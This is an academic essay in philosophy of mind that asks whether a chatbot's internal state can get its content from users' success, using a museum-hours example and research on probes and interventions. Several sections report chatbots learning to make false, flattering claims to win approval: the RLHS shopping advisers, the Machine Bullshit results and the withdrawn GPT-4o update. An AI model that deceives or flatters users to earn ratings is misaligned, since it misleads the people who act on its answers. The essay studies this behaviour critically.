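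If readers rate each answer as soon as they have read it, they rate good news higher. "Open" gets an average approval of 0.9 and "closed" gets 0.5, whether or not the answer is true. A chatbot that always says "open" therefore averages 0.90, while one that always tells the truth averages (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.74.

Now suppose the developer waits until Monday evening and scores what happened to each reader. Getting in scores 1 and a wasted trip scores 0. Staying at home scores 0.6, because it is worse than seeing the paintings but better than travelling to a locked door. Always saying "open" now averages 0.60, and telling the truth averages (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.84.

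| What the chatbot says | Approval before the visit | Outcome after it |
|---|---|---|
| Always "open" | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Always "closed" | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The truth | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so approval feedback pushes the chatbot toward saying "open" every time, while outcome feedback pushes it toward the true answer.

### What each kind of feedback does to *m*

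In consumer-based teleosemantics, the content of *m* depends on which condition explains why the answers it caused were rewarded. Under outcome feedback, the answer "open" received a reward of 1 when the museum was open and 0 when it was closed. Training therefore favours a state that tracks opening hours, so *m*, like *b*, means that the museum is open on Mondays.

Under approval feedback, "open" earns 0.9 either way, so the best chatbot in this example never changes its answer and doesn't need to track anything. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, study communication as a game between a sender and a receiver, and find no content in such unchanging signals. If the sender gives the same signal whatever the world is like, the receiver learns nothing from it and does best to ignore it.

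Tracking readers' hopes helps the model once those hopes differ. Suppose 20 of the 100 readers want an excuse to stay at home and hope to hear "closed", and their hopes are unrelated to the actual hours. Always saying "open" now scores 0.82, telling the truth scores about 0.72, and telling each reader what they hope to hear scores 0.90. Training then favours a state that responds to wording such as "please tell me it's open". If *m* is that state, it means that the reader hopes to hear "open". Ana may still get into the museum, but the truth of *m* doesn't explain why she succeeds.

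A signal can keep its content even when some senders benefit from misusing it. In one of Shea and colleagues' examples, high-quality males always display to females and low-quality males sometimes do. A female gains from mating only if the male is of high quality, so the display means that the male is of high quality, and it is false when a low-quality male makes it. Displaying is a greater burden for low-quality males, which discourages them from doing it all the time. Approval feedback imposes no such burden on false answers in the museum example, since "open" gets as much approval when the museum is closed as when it is open.

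In practice, raters usually have some idea whether an answer is true. A reader who lives opposite the museum would mark down a false answer about it, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Approval feedback selects for what readers hope is true only to the extent that raters can't tell which answers are false.

### Experiments with immediate and later ratings

The museum figures are invented, but Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar split in experiments. They trained small language models to advise customers in a simulated shop. A larger language model played the customer, who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask about the products' features, all of which the adviser could see. In one version of the training, the customer judged the advice right after deciding what to buy. In the other, it first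 learned how the purchase had turned out. An adviser trained the first way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while one trained the second way said that none of the televisions on offer had it.

The researchers then tried both kinds of adviser on 200 people. Each person questioned an adviser, decided whether to buy a product and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

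| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying an unsuitable product scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. More expensive suitable products scored lower than the cheapest. The first ratings were almost equal, so a developer could not have told from those alone which adviser was sending people to the wrong product.

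Training with hindsight also improved the models' scores on general tests of truthfulness, although the researchers had trained them only on shopping. That suggests the training changed more than how the models described televisions. The experiment shows what readers' success would select for, but no real customer's success shaped these models. The outcomes came from a simulation, so if the simulation had wrongly counted some televisions as 8K, the training would have rewarded the models for making the same mistake.

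In a second paper, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) test how immediate feedback affects a model that already has the relevant information. They told the adviser that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, that the product lacked the feature, or nothing either way. Before training on immediate satisfaction, the adviser claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8 per cent of cases where it had been told the product lacked it, and in 20.9 per cent of cases where it had no information. After training, these figures were 67.9 and 84.5 per cent.

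The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice test. These estimates changed less than its claims did, and the researchers concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. The test measures another kind of output and doesn't identify a particular internal state, but the result suggests that a chatbot trained on approval could keep one state that tracks opening hours while another, which tracks hopes, produces "open". The second state would be *m*, because it causes the answer. The facts also kept some influence on the adviser's answers after training, since it still claimed the feature more often when the product had it, in 97.8 per cent of cases.

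### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into the problem when it released an update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' ratings, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April. A post on its user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes its first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

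OpenAI's later account is more cautious. The company had made several changes at once, including changes to the model's memory and training data, and thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. So the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it shows that a second round of approval feedback may fail to catch what the first one caused. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. When the company withdrew the update, it was applying its own standards of good behaviour as well as reacting to users, and those standards also affect which states survive.

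*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar gap between ratings and consequences for Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The study looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which they let the chatbot make value judgements or personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than average. Some people who had sent messages the chatbot wrote for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study mostly measured the potential for harm, so it doesn't show how often a thumbs-up preceded a bad outcome.

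One remedy is to trust a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. A developer would then discard Ana's thumbs-up on Saturday and keep what she reports on Monday. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users, recommends this rule, along with adding verified outcomes where they exist. It also suggests learning from actions such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, which may reveal a problem that a polite user wouldn't mention, but warns that behaviour is a biased signal too.

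### Open, or worth the risk?

In the first calculation, outcome feedback seems to give *m* the right content only because the chatbot always had correct information. Usually a chatbot has to rely on evidence of varying quality. Suppose the 100 museums fall into three groups.

| The chatbot's evidence | Museums | Open on Mondays | Average outcome of "open" | Average outcome of "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
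| A notice from this month says "open" | 40 | 36 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| An old web page says "open" | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| A recent page says "closed" | 30 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the chance that a museum is open is *p*, a reader who goes earns *p* on average and one who stays at home earns 0.6, so a reader does best to go only if *p* is above 0.6. Outcome feedback trains the chatbot to say "open" for the first two groups, which sends 70 people out, 13 of whom find the museum closed. If the chance were 0.55, the chatbot would learn to say "closed" about museums that were more likely to be open than not.

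The state behind the 70 answers could mean that the museum is open, in which case it is false 13 times. It could also mean that a visit is worth the risk, and then it is true all 70 times. On this second reading, a visitor who finds the door locked has been unlucky, but *m* was not wrong.

Shea and colleagues' method supports the first description. Their baseline is the most that the receiver could get on average without signals, which here is 0.6, whether everyone goes or everyone stays at home. A condition counts toward a signal's content only if acting on the signal in that condition gives both sides more than their baseline. Readers who go because the chatbot said "open" get 1 if the museum is open and 0 if it is closed, and the model gets the same reward. So "open" means that the museum is open, however many of these answers are false. If the later layers have the function of producing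 answers that work in this way, *m* has the same content.

The method assigns no content to "closed", because staying at home earns exactly the baseline of 0.6. This is odd, since "closed" saves people from wasted trips. Shea and colleagues accept a similar result for a mating signal that benefits neither side, but they say their baseline may need changing for some other games. Comparing "closed" with the wasted trip it prevents would probably solve the problem.

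A defender of the second description can object that training rewards a way of answering for its average results. The chatbot says "open" based on old web pages because the average reward for doing so is 0.7, which is more than 0.6, and that is a fact about risk. But the average is 0.7 only because 21 of the 30 museums were open. The nine wasted trips lowered the reward for saying "open", so they can't be part of what made that answer worth giving.

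Animals face the same choice between caution and accuracy. Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, discusses Stephen Stich's argument that natural selection may favour a creature that is often wrong. A mouse that runs from every shadow will usually be wrong about cats, but it may outlive a mouse that waits until it sees a cat. Nanay uses Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between two kinds of reliability: how often a belief is true when the animal has it, and how often the animal has the belief when it would be true. In the museum example, 57 of the 70 "open" answers are true, and the chatbot says "open" about 57 of the 60 museums that are open. If wasted trips were worse, so that staying at home counted as 0.8, the chatbot would learn to say "open" only on the evidence of a recent notice. Then 36 of 40 such answers would be true, but it would miss 24 open museums.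 The severity of a mistake changes how much evidence *m* requires but not what makes a trip succeed, which is a reason to keep severity out of the content.

Papineau gives another reply in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, where he sets aside cautious bets and considers only full beliefs, as Whyte's principle does. This works for *m* if the same state also occurs when the evidence is conclusive. It is less helpful if the model has one state that represents the chance of opening and another that switches on when that chance is above 0.6, since it was never the second state's function to distinguish certainty from a good bet.

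Millikan can accept something from both descriptions. Withrington explains in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that Millikan thinks animal signals both describe a situation and direct a response. A vervet's snake call, for example, means both that there is a snake and that the others should climb. *m* could likewise describe the museum as open and direct the later layers to recommend a visit. The risk would then affect when the direction is appropriate, but the truth of the description would still depend on the museum's hours.

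Withrington doubts that benefit alone can give signals such simple descriptions. Marmosets have a call for insects, but insects benefit them because they contain protein, so a theory based on benefit seems to imply that the call means "protein". Running from a leopard helps a vervet only if the leopard is hunting, so the leopard call would mean "hungry leopard" or "leopard with cubs to feed". Similarly, *m* might mean that the museum is open, the trams are running and the paintings are on display. Withrington therefore also requires that what a signal represents be one of the things that normally cause the sender to produce it. Marmosets call because they see insects, not because they detect protein. Applied to a chatbot, this rule would exclude the trams, which have no effect on *m*, and keep the opening hours, which affect it through the notices that museums publish. The notices also cause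 *m*, but the benefit requirement excludes them because a notice doesn't help a reader if the museum is closed.

### Readers with different aims and costs

Readers don't all want the same thing from an answer. Suppose Ben comes to trust the chatbot but still wants to sketch the museum with nobody on the steps. He benefits from going when the museum is closed, while Ana benefits from going when it is open. If the chatbot can't tell which of them is asking, no state that tracks whether a visit is worthwhile will serve both.

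*Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, by Martínez, uses a mathematical model to show why such cases favour reporting the facts. An animal chooses between items using a signal based on a detectable property, such as smell. When a medium smell is always best, signals that rank items by usefulness score 0.67 on average, against 0.48 for the best signals that preserve the order of the smells. The paper then adds a second situation, loosely based on bark beetles, in which a weak smell is best on dark trees and a strong smell on light ones. The part of the animal that receives the signal and decides knows the colour of the tree. Signals that preserve the order of the smells now score 0.66, and the best alternative scores 0.44. The sender does better to report the smell and leave its use to the receiver, which knows more about the situation. This advantage disappears when the two situations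 call for nearly the same smell. So if almost all readers want what Ana wants, Ben's needs will put little pressure on the model to track the hours themselves.

Readers with the same aim may also differ in how much they lose from a wasted trip. Someone who lives next door loses little by trying a museum that has a 70 per cent chance of being open, while someone four hours away should probably stay at home. Neither "open" nor "closed" suits both, but an answer such as "probably open, but the page is old" lets each of them judge whether the trip is worth it. Outcome feedback from both would favour a model that could give that answer, and the state behind it would represent how likely the museum is to be open.

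But if readers mention their journeys, a model might learn to say "open" to the neighbour and "closed" to the traveller on the same evidence. The reader's journey would then be among the causes of *m*, as well as part of what made the answer useful, so even Withrington's rule wouldn't exclude it. For that model, "worth the risk" would be the better description. The two models differ in whether *m* changes when the reader's journey changes but the evidence about the museum stays the same.

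### False answers that help

Outcome feedback can also reward falsehoods. Papineau discusses the idea that natural selection has made people inclined to believe, before an unavoidable fight, that they won't get hurt. This belief may be useful because it stops them flinching, even if it is usually false. Concluding that the belief is true whenever it helps someone fight would be absurd. Papineau replies that the normal purpose of beliefs is to guide people to what they want, and that stopping them flinching is a special purpose that conflicts with it. In his example, Cuthbert Coward wants above all to stay unhurt, so a false belief that he is safe doesn't get him what he wants, even if it gets him to fight.

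A chatbot might similarly learn to tell visitors that the museum's lift is broken if its developer rewarded it for improving their health. The visitors would get fitter by climbing the stairs, but those who wanted to take the lift wouldn't get what they wanted. Papineau's distinction lets us set the health benefit aside if the chatbot's answers normally persist because they help readers get what they want. In people, a general system of beliefs and desires supplies this normal purpose. A chatbot's answers have it only if training gave it to them, and if the developer rewarded only health improvements, the answers would have no other purpose.

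A falsehood that gives readers what they want is harder to set aside. Suppose the last cable car down a mountain leaves at 5 p.m. and most walkers run half an hour late. A chatbot that says 4:30 gets more of them down than one that says 5, so outcome feedback favours it. Its answer is false, and so is the belief a walker forms from it. But the answer works because the last cable car leaves at 5. By Papineau's rule, the state that produces the answer therefore means that the last cable car leaves at 5, so the state is true. In this case readers' success gives the model's state a truth condition, but a different one from that of the readers' beliefs.

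That arrangement would last only while most people used the answer the same way. A punctual walker would leave the summit early and miss the sunset, and someone meeting a friend off the last ropeway would arrive half an hour too soon. If enough people reported these failures, the chatbot would do better to give the real time and tell walkers to allow an extra half hour.

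## Testing whether readers' success depends on the model's internal state

Whatever condition the feedback selected for, it could have strengthened *m* only if readers' success depended on *m*. For that, the answer has to depend on *m*, and readers' success has to depend on which answer they get. If either dependence is missing, changing *m* makes no difference to whether readers succeed, so we can't use their success to determine what *m* is about.

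Researchers can test the first link by changing the answer, leaving the museum as it is, and checking whether Ana still gets in. They can test the second by changing *m*, leaving her question as it is, and checking whether the answer changes. Experiments with today's readers can also show whether earlier readers like them could have given *m* a function.

### From the answer to the reader's success

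Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 people in the UK patient descriptions that doctors had written for the study. Each person chose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups could each consult a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

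Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right response 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2 per cent of the time. People without a model chose the right response about as often as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

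In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave the model only part of the information it needed. Some information in the models' answers was also lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but they suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which only 34 per cent were correct. The conditions that people finally listed were correct 38.7 per cent of the time, so people were not very good at picking out the right suggestions. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

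A model can answer well when tested alone while its readers do badly. What this means for *m* depends on where the exchange goes wrong. If a patient forgets to mention a symptom, the model may give a good answer about a milder illness, and the state behind that answer may be true of the patient as described. If the patient mentions every symptom but picks the wrong one of two suggestions, the state behind the right suggestion isn't made false, just as Carla's misreading didn't make *m* false. The models' score of 94.9 per cent might help to show that their states are about illnesses, but it doesn't show that readers' success had anything to do with what those states are about.

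Breakdowns like these also reduce how much a model can learn from its readers' results. Suppose 95 of every 100 readers who receive a true answer about a museum get in, and 5 of every 100 who receive a false one do. If the model receives a reward of 1 each time a reader gets in, true answers receive 0.90 more reward on average. If many readers misunderstand or ignore the answers, the figures might be 55 and 45, and the difference would be only 0.10. Training would still favour true answers, but it might favour short ones more strongly if readers found those easier to follow. Readers' success would then shape the states that control an answer's wording more than the states that track opening hours.

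Developers can't avoid the problem by simulating the readers. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different cases. An outcome may therefore depend on the answer much less in a real shop than in a simulated one.

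Some readers benefit more from a model than others. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a model picked the correct main diagnosis in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for 34 students without one. On a case of a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. Medical students probably know better than most people which symptoms to mention and how to judge a suggestion.

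*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025, in which 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without a model's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with help and 2.0 per cent in the group without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The officers read the model's output, but the trial measured what happened to their patients. This adds a step that was absent in Ana's case, since a patient may not recover even after a correct diagnosis. Failures were also rare without the model, which left little room for its answers to improve the results.

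People do act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice. More than 60 per cent did so even when the advice had serious consequences or was hard to reverse. But their well-being had not improved more than the control group's.

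This result doesn't show that the advice failed. On Whyte's principle, an action succeeds if it fulfils the desire behind it, so someone who wanted a new job and got one has succeeded even if the job makes them no happier. The study didn't measure success in this sense, and it relied on people's own reports of what they did. Still, these reports are better evidence of action than stated intentions, which are the main evidence in much of the research on self-diagnosis with chatbots, according to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*.

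None of these trials varied whether the answers were true, which is what the first link is about. Comparing chatbot users with people who have no chatbot can show whether chatbots help, but not how much success depends on the answer, because people might rely on a chatbot completely and still do no better than people with a search engine.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, controlled whether the answers were true. The paper came out in November 2026, but the experiments used models from 2025, with GPT-4.5 in the first and GPT-5 in the last. In the first experiment, 123 students answered two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the fifth conversation, GPT-4.5 always argued against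 the student's own answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

| Fifth conversation | Students who were right before | Students who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model argued for the true answer | 0% | 76% |
| The model argued for the false answer | 100% | 18% |

Whether students ended up right depended heavily on which answer the model gave them. They were easy to persuade and couldn't tell the true answers from the false ones, which made the first link strong. The overall averages don't show this, because the share of students who were right only fell from 51 per cent before this conversation to 47 per cent after it.

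The link weakens when readers discover that a model is unreliable. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to accept 67 per cent of a reliable model's answers and 21 per cent of an unreliable model's. Without this feedback, they accepted 38 per cent of the reliable model's answers and 48 per cent of the unreliable one's. Poor reasons can also make readers less likely to follow advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly.

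Ana's question is more like the students' questions than the patients'. It has two possible answers, she doesn't have to describe any symptoms, and the reply fits in one sentence. So the first link is probably strong in her case, though it might be weak if she asked the same chatbot about a headache. More capable models should give better answers to both questions, but Bean and colleagues think it's unclear whether users will benefit.

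### From the internal state to the answer

To test the second link, researchers first have to find *m*. They often begin with a probe, a separate program trained to predict some fact from a model's activations. They could record the activations while the model processes questions about several hundred museums, and label each recording by whether the museum opens on Mondays. They would then train the probe on some recordings and test it on the rest. The probe receives only activations, so if it does well on the new museums, the activations carry information about opening hours.

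A state can carry information that nothing uses. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour, and the pattern of colours happens to match something in the person's surroundings. The colours wouldn't represent that thing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Similarly, a probe may detect a pattern that the model's later layers don't use.

Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. They might take the activations the model produces for a museum that is closed on Mondays and insert them while it processes Ana's question. If the chatbot now tells her that her museum is closed, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the answer depends on the state they changed.

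In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind, which Williams describes. They trained probes to estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then shifted the activations so that the probe's estimate moved toward the city's real location or away from it, and asked the model which country the city was in. The answers got much worse when the estimate moved away and only slightly better when it moved closer, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

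*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | How *m* might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | It is often wrong about famous museums |
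| Coherence | The state fits logically with related states and doesn't change when someone rewords the question | It marks both "open on Mondays" and "not open on Mondays" as true |
| Uniformity | The same kind of state works for different subjects | It marks truths about museums but not about trains |
| Use | The model uses the state as a belief to help produce its output | The answer stays the same when the state changes |

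No single condition is enough. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that distinguished true from false sentences with over 80 per cent accuracy on common facts. But when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that in any practical set of test sentences, truth may be hard to separate from other properties, such as being true and easy to check online. The same problem arises with museums because most published opening hours are correct. A probe that seems to have found a state about a museum may instead have found one about its listing.

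The state *m* can have a truth condition without meeting all four conditions. The frog's signal has one, although it doesn't help the frog keep track of truths on other subjects. Uniformity therefore matters more to whether *m* is a belief than to whether it has content. Use is harder to drop as a requirement for content, because a state that never affects the answer can't help any reader succeed.

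Later work has answered some objections to probes but has not settled whether models have beliefs. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found that true and false statements separate along one direction in the activations of large models. By changing activations along that direction, they could make a model treat a true statement as false. Bürger and colleagues found two such directions, one that separates true from false statements in general and another that also depends on whether the statement contains a negation.

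Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can tell belief from acceptance, which is treating something as settled for a practical purpose without necessarily believing it. A person may accept different things as the stakes change, but their beliefs should change only with the evidence. If a chatbot gave the neighbour and the distant traveller different answers on the same evidence, its state might be acceptance rather than belief. To find out, researchers would have to vary the stakes and track both *m* and the answer. Friedman and Duede recommend this kind of testing across many situations, because even complete access to a model's activations may not show what role a state plays.

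The second link can also be hard to demonstrate when a probe works well. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small maze drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move. A probe could detect whether the model had the key from its activations before it began to reason, with 100 per cent accuracy in situations new to the probe. Another program could estimate how firmly the model had settled on a move from its activations near the end of the reasoning.

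The researchers then tried to change the move by altering the activations near the end of the reasoning. Pushing them toward a chosen move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, the same rate as a random push of equal size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from a different decision switched the model to that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases. Editing the written reasoning changed the move far more often. Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct always changed the move if the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, the sentence changed the move 62.5 per cent of the time.

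Okcu and colleagues point out that the failed edits don't prove that the model didn't use the information, since other edits might have worked. The experiment also shows why the timing of an intervention matters. Suppose a chatbot writes "the museum opens on Mondays" in its reasoning and then bases its answer on that sentence. Changing the state that produced the sentence may have no effect once the sentence is written. Researchers would need to change the state before the model writes the sentence, then let it redo its reasoning from that point.

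### Does success depend on the hours or on the listings?

Even if *m* affects the answer, *m* may match the museum's hours only because it matches what people write about them. Abdou and colleagues found that the names of similar colours produce similar patterns of activation in language models. Williams warns that the models may be using the activations' match with how colour words occur in text. The way these words occur partly mirrors the colours, so the activations' match with the colours themselves could be a side effect.

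His test changes the model's match with the world and its match with patterns in text independently. It needs cases where the world and the text differ. For example, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", although Canberra is the capital. Researchers would adjust the activations in one layer to match the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the common word pairs instead, and compare the effects on the model's success. If matching the real capitals helps more, that is evidence that the model succeeds by using a match with the world. Chen and colleagues tested only the match with real locations, so their results leave open whether a match with patterns in text would have explained the models' success better.

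The test also depends on what counts as success. Chen and colleagues scored their two models by whether they named the right country, although both had been trained only to predict text. Williams, given his view of training history, would have scored them by how probable their answers were.

We can extend the test by counting how many readers succeed. Suppose each of 100 museums opens on only one of Monday and Tuesday, with half open on each day. All of them switched to the other day this month, so most texts list the wrong one. For each museum, a reader gives the chatbot a notice from the museum, which says only that it has swapped its Monday and Tuesday hours. The reader asks which of the two days to visit, and goes on the day the chatbot names. The chatbot therefore has to combine the notice with what it learned about the old hours.

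Researchers find *m* by learning which pattern of activation goes with Monday and which with Tuesday, using other museums that haven't changed their hours. The listed day and the real day are the same for these museums, so the researchers can't yet tell which one *m* tracks. They then repeat the 100 conversations three times with new readers, first shifting *m* toward the museum's real opening day, then shifting it toward the day most texts list, and finally making a random change of the same size. The table gives invented figures for four possible results.

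| Readers who get in, out of 100 | *m* unchanged | *m* shifted to the real day | *m* shifted to the listed day | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The later layers use *m* as the current opening day | 84 | 93 | 12 | 83 |
| The later layers use *m* as the old opening day | 84 | 10 | 90 | 83 |
| The answer doesn't depend on *m* | 84 | 84 | 83 | 83 |
| Readers ignore the answer | 51 | 50 | 52 | 49 |

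In the first row, readers get in when *m* matches the day the museum is now open. Both links hold, and the truth condition that readers' success suggests for *m* is also the truth condition of their beliefs.

Most readers in the second row get in when *m* matches the listing, but their success depends on *m* matching the museum's old hours, because the later layers reverse *m* in response to the notice. Suppose one listing had always wrongly said Monday when the museum opened on Tuesdays. After the swap, the museum opens on Mondays. If *m* matched the listing, the chatbot would reverse Monday to Tuesday and the reader would find the door locked. If *m* matched the old hours, the chatbot would reverse Tuesday to Monday and the reader would get in. Readers' success therefore suggests that *m* is about when the museum used to open, not what texts say, whereas their own beliefs are about when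 it opens now.

The third row gives no evidence for the second link. The researchers may have found a state that the later layers don't use, or they may have changed the right state in the wrong way or too late. To interpret the fourth row, they would also need a record of the answers. If the chatbot named the right day 93 times after the first shift and 12 times after the second, but about half the readers got in each time, then *m* controlled the answers and the readers ignored them.

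A result like the first row could also come from a state that only prepares the chatbot to write the word "Monday". To rule this out, the researchers can ask the chatbot which of the two days the museum is closed. A state that only prepares a word would produce "Monday" again, whereas a state about the museum being open on Monday would lead to "Tuesday". They could also ask whether someone will answer the front desk's phone on Monday. If the same shift in *m* produces suitable answers to all these questions, the opening day explains its effects better than any word does. This is like comparing Ana's trip, phone call and bet, except that the researchers change the model's state instead of asking what Ana would do with her belief.

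Even the result in the first row wouldn't show that readers' success gave *m* a function, because the test shows how the model uses *m* now, not why it came to use it that way. A model trained only to predict text could produce the same result.

Researchers who have saved copies of a model from different stages of its training could use the test to learn how it came to rely on *m*. Suppose that shifting *m* from the listed day to the real day got 9 more readers in before the developer trained the model on readers' reports, and 81 more afterwards, as in the first row. The reports may have caused the increase, but any further training might have done the same. The developer could check by training a second copy on the same reports, shuffled so that they no longer matched the answers readers had acted on. If the increase appeared only in the copy trained on the unshuffled reports, that would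 be good evidence that earlier readers' success helps to explain why the model relies on *m*.

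## Deciding whether content that depends on users belongs to the model

If a model passes all these tests, its answers depend on *m*, readers' success depends on those answers, and the model relies on *m* partly because earlier readers succeeded. On Millikan's or Shea's theory, *m* can then be about the museum. But it was people who wanted to see museums, travelled to them and reported what they found. So *m* might still have only derived content, which a thing has only because others interpret it or assign it a use.

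### From a fuel gauge to a human adviser

The philosopher Fred Dretske used instruments such as fuel gauges to explain derived content. The position of a fuel gauge's pointer carries information about both the fuel in the tank and the current in the gauge's wiring. It represents the fuel because people use it to check the fuel. A mechanic testing the wiring could use the same gauge, unchanged, to measure the current.

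Richardson (1996) explains in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* that Dretske's larger aim was to show how a physical thing could have meaning that isn't derived. Dretske thought that some states have the function of indicating something even though nobody assigned them that function. For example, according to *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*, if an animal's state has the function of indicating that it's dark, then the state's content is that it's dark.

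Unlike the gauge, a coin-operated machine has an internal state that controls what it does. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes an American drinks machine whose coin detector goes into a state called Q when someone inserts a US quarter. Some worthless slugs also put it into Q, and those cases are errors. Suppose someone installs a new detector of this type in Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and material as a US quarter. Both coins put it into Q, but there the quarter-balboa is the right coin and the US quarter counts as a slug. Dennett concludes that only the shared intentions of its designers, builders, owners and users make the device a detector of one coin or the other. The drinks machine uses Q, so it isn't enough for *m* that the later layers use it.

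A detection dog, unlike the drinks machine, learns. A handler searches luggage for explosives and throws the dog a ball whenever it sits beside a bag that turns out to contain some. The dog comes to rely on a brain state that responds to the smell, because sitting in response to that state led to the ball. If the handler decided tomorrow to treat sitting as a sign that a bag is safe, the dog would still sit beside explosives, and the history behind its state would be the same. To give the state a new function, the handler would have to retrain the dog. In this respect, a chatbot trained on readers' reports is more like the dog than the drinks machine. But the dog wants the ball, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot wants anything.

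A human adviser has aims beyond her job. Dora works at the tourist office and learned most of what she knows about opening hours from visitors who came back to thank her or complain. Her belief that the museum opens on Mondays depends on other people's successes and failures as much as *m* does, yet we wouldn't call its content derived. She can use the belief to meet a friend at the museum, to guess when its café will be busy, or to mislead a visitor she dislikes. The belief would still be useful to her if nobody asked her about the museum again. In an ordinary chatbot, *m* only helps to produce answers, which other people act on.

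### Content that comes through other people

Dora's belief came to her through other people, but it doesn't need anyone to interpret it. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on this distinction in their example of enriched uranium. Most people know of it only through others, but their thoughts are about uranium "irrespective of any interpreter's gloss", and Coelho Mollo and Millière say the same of a model's states. They want to determine whether those states have content without an interpreter, which is a different question from how the states came to have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar argument that we can use words to refer to the Andromeda galaxy without perceiving it.

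The uranium example is about how information reaches a state, but the same point seems to apply to functions. If truffle dogs' noses can get a function from what their breeder wants, *m* could get one from visits that mattered to earlier readers.

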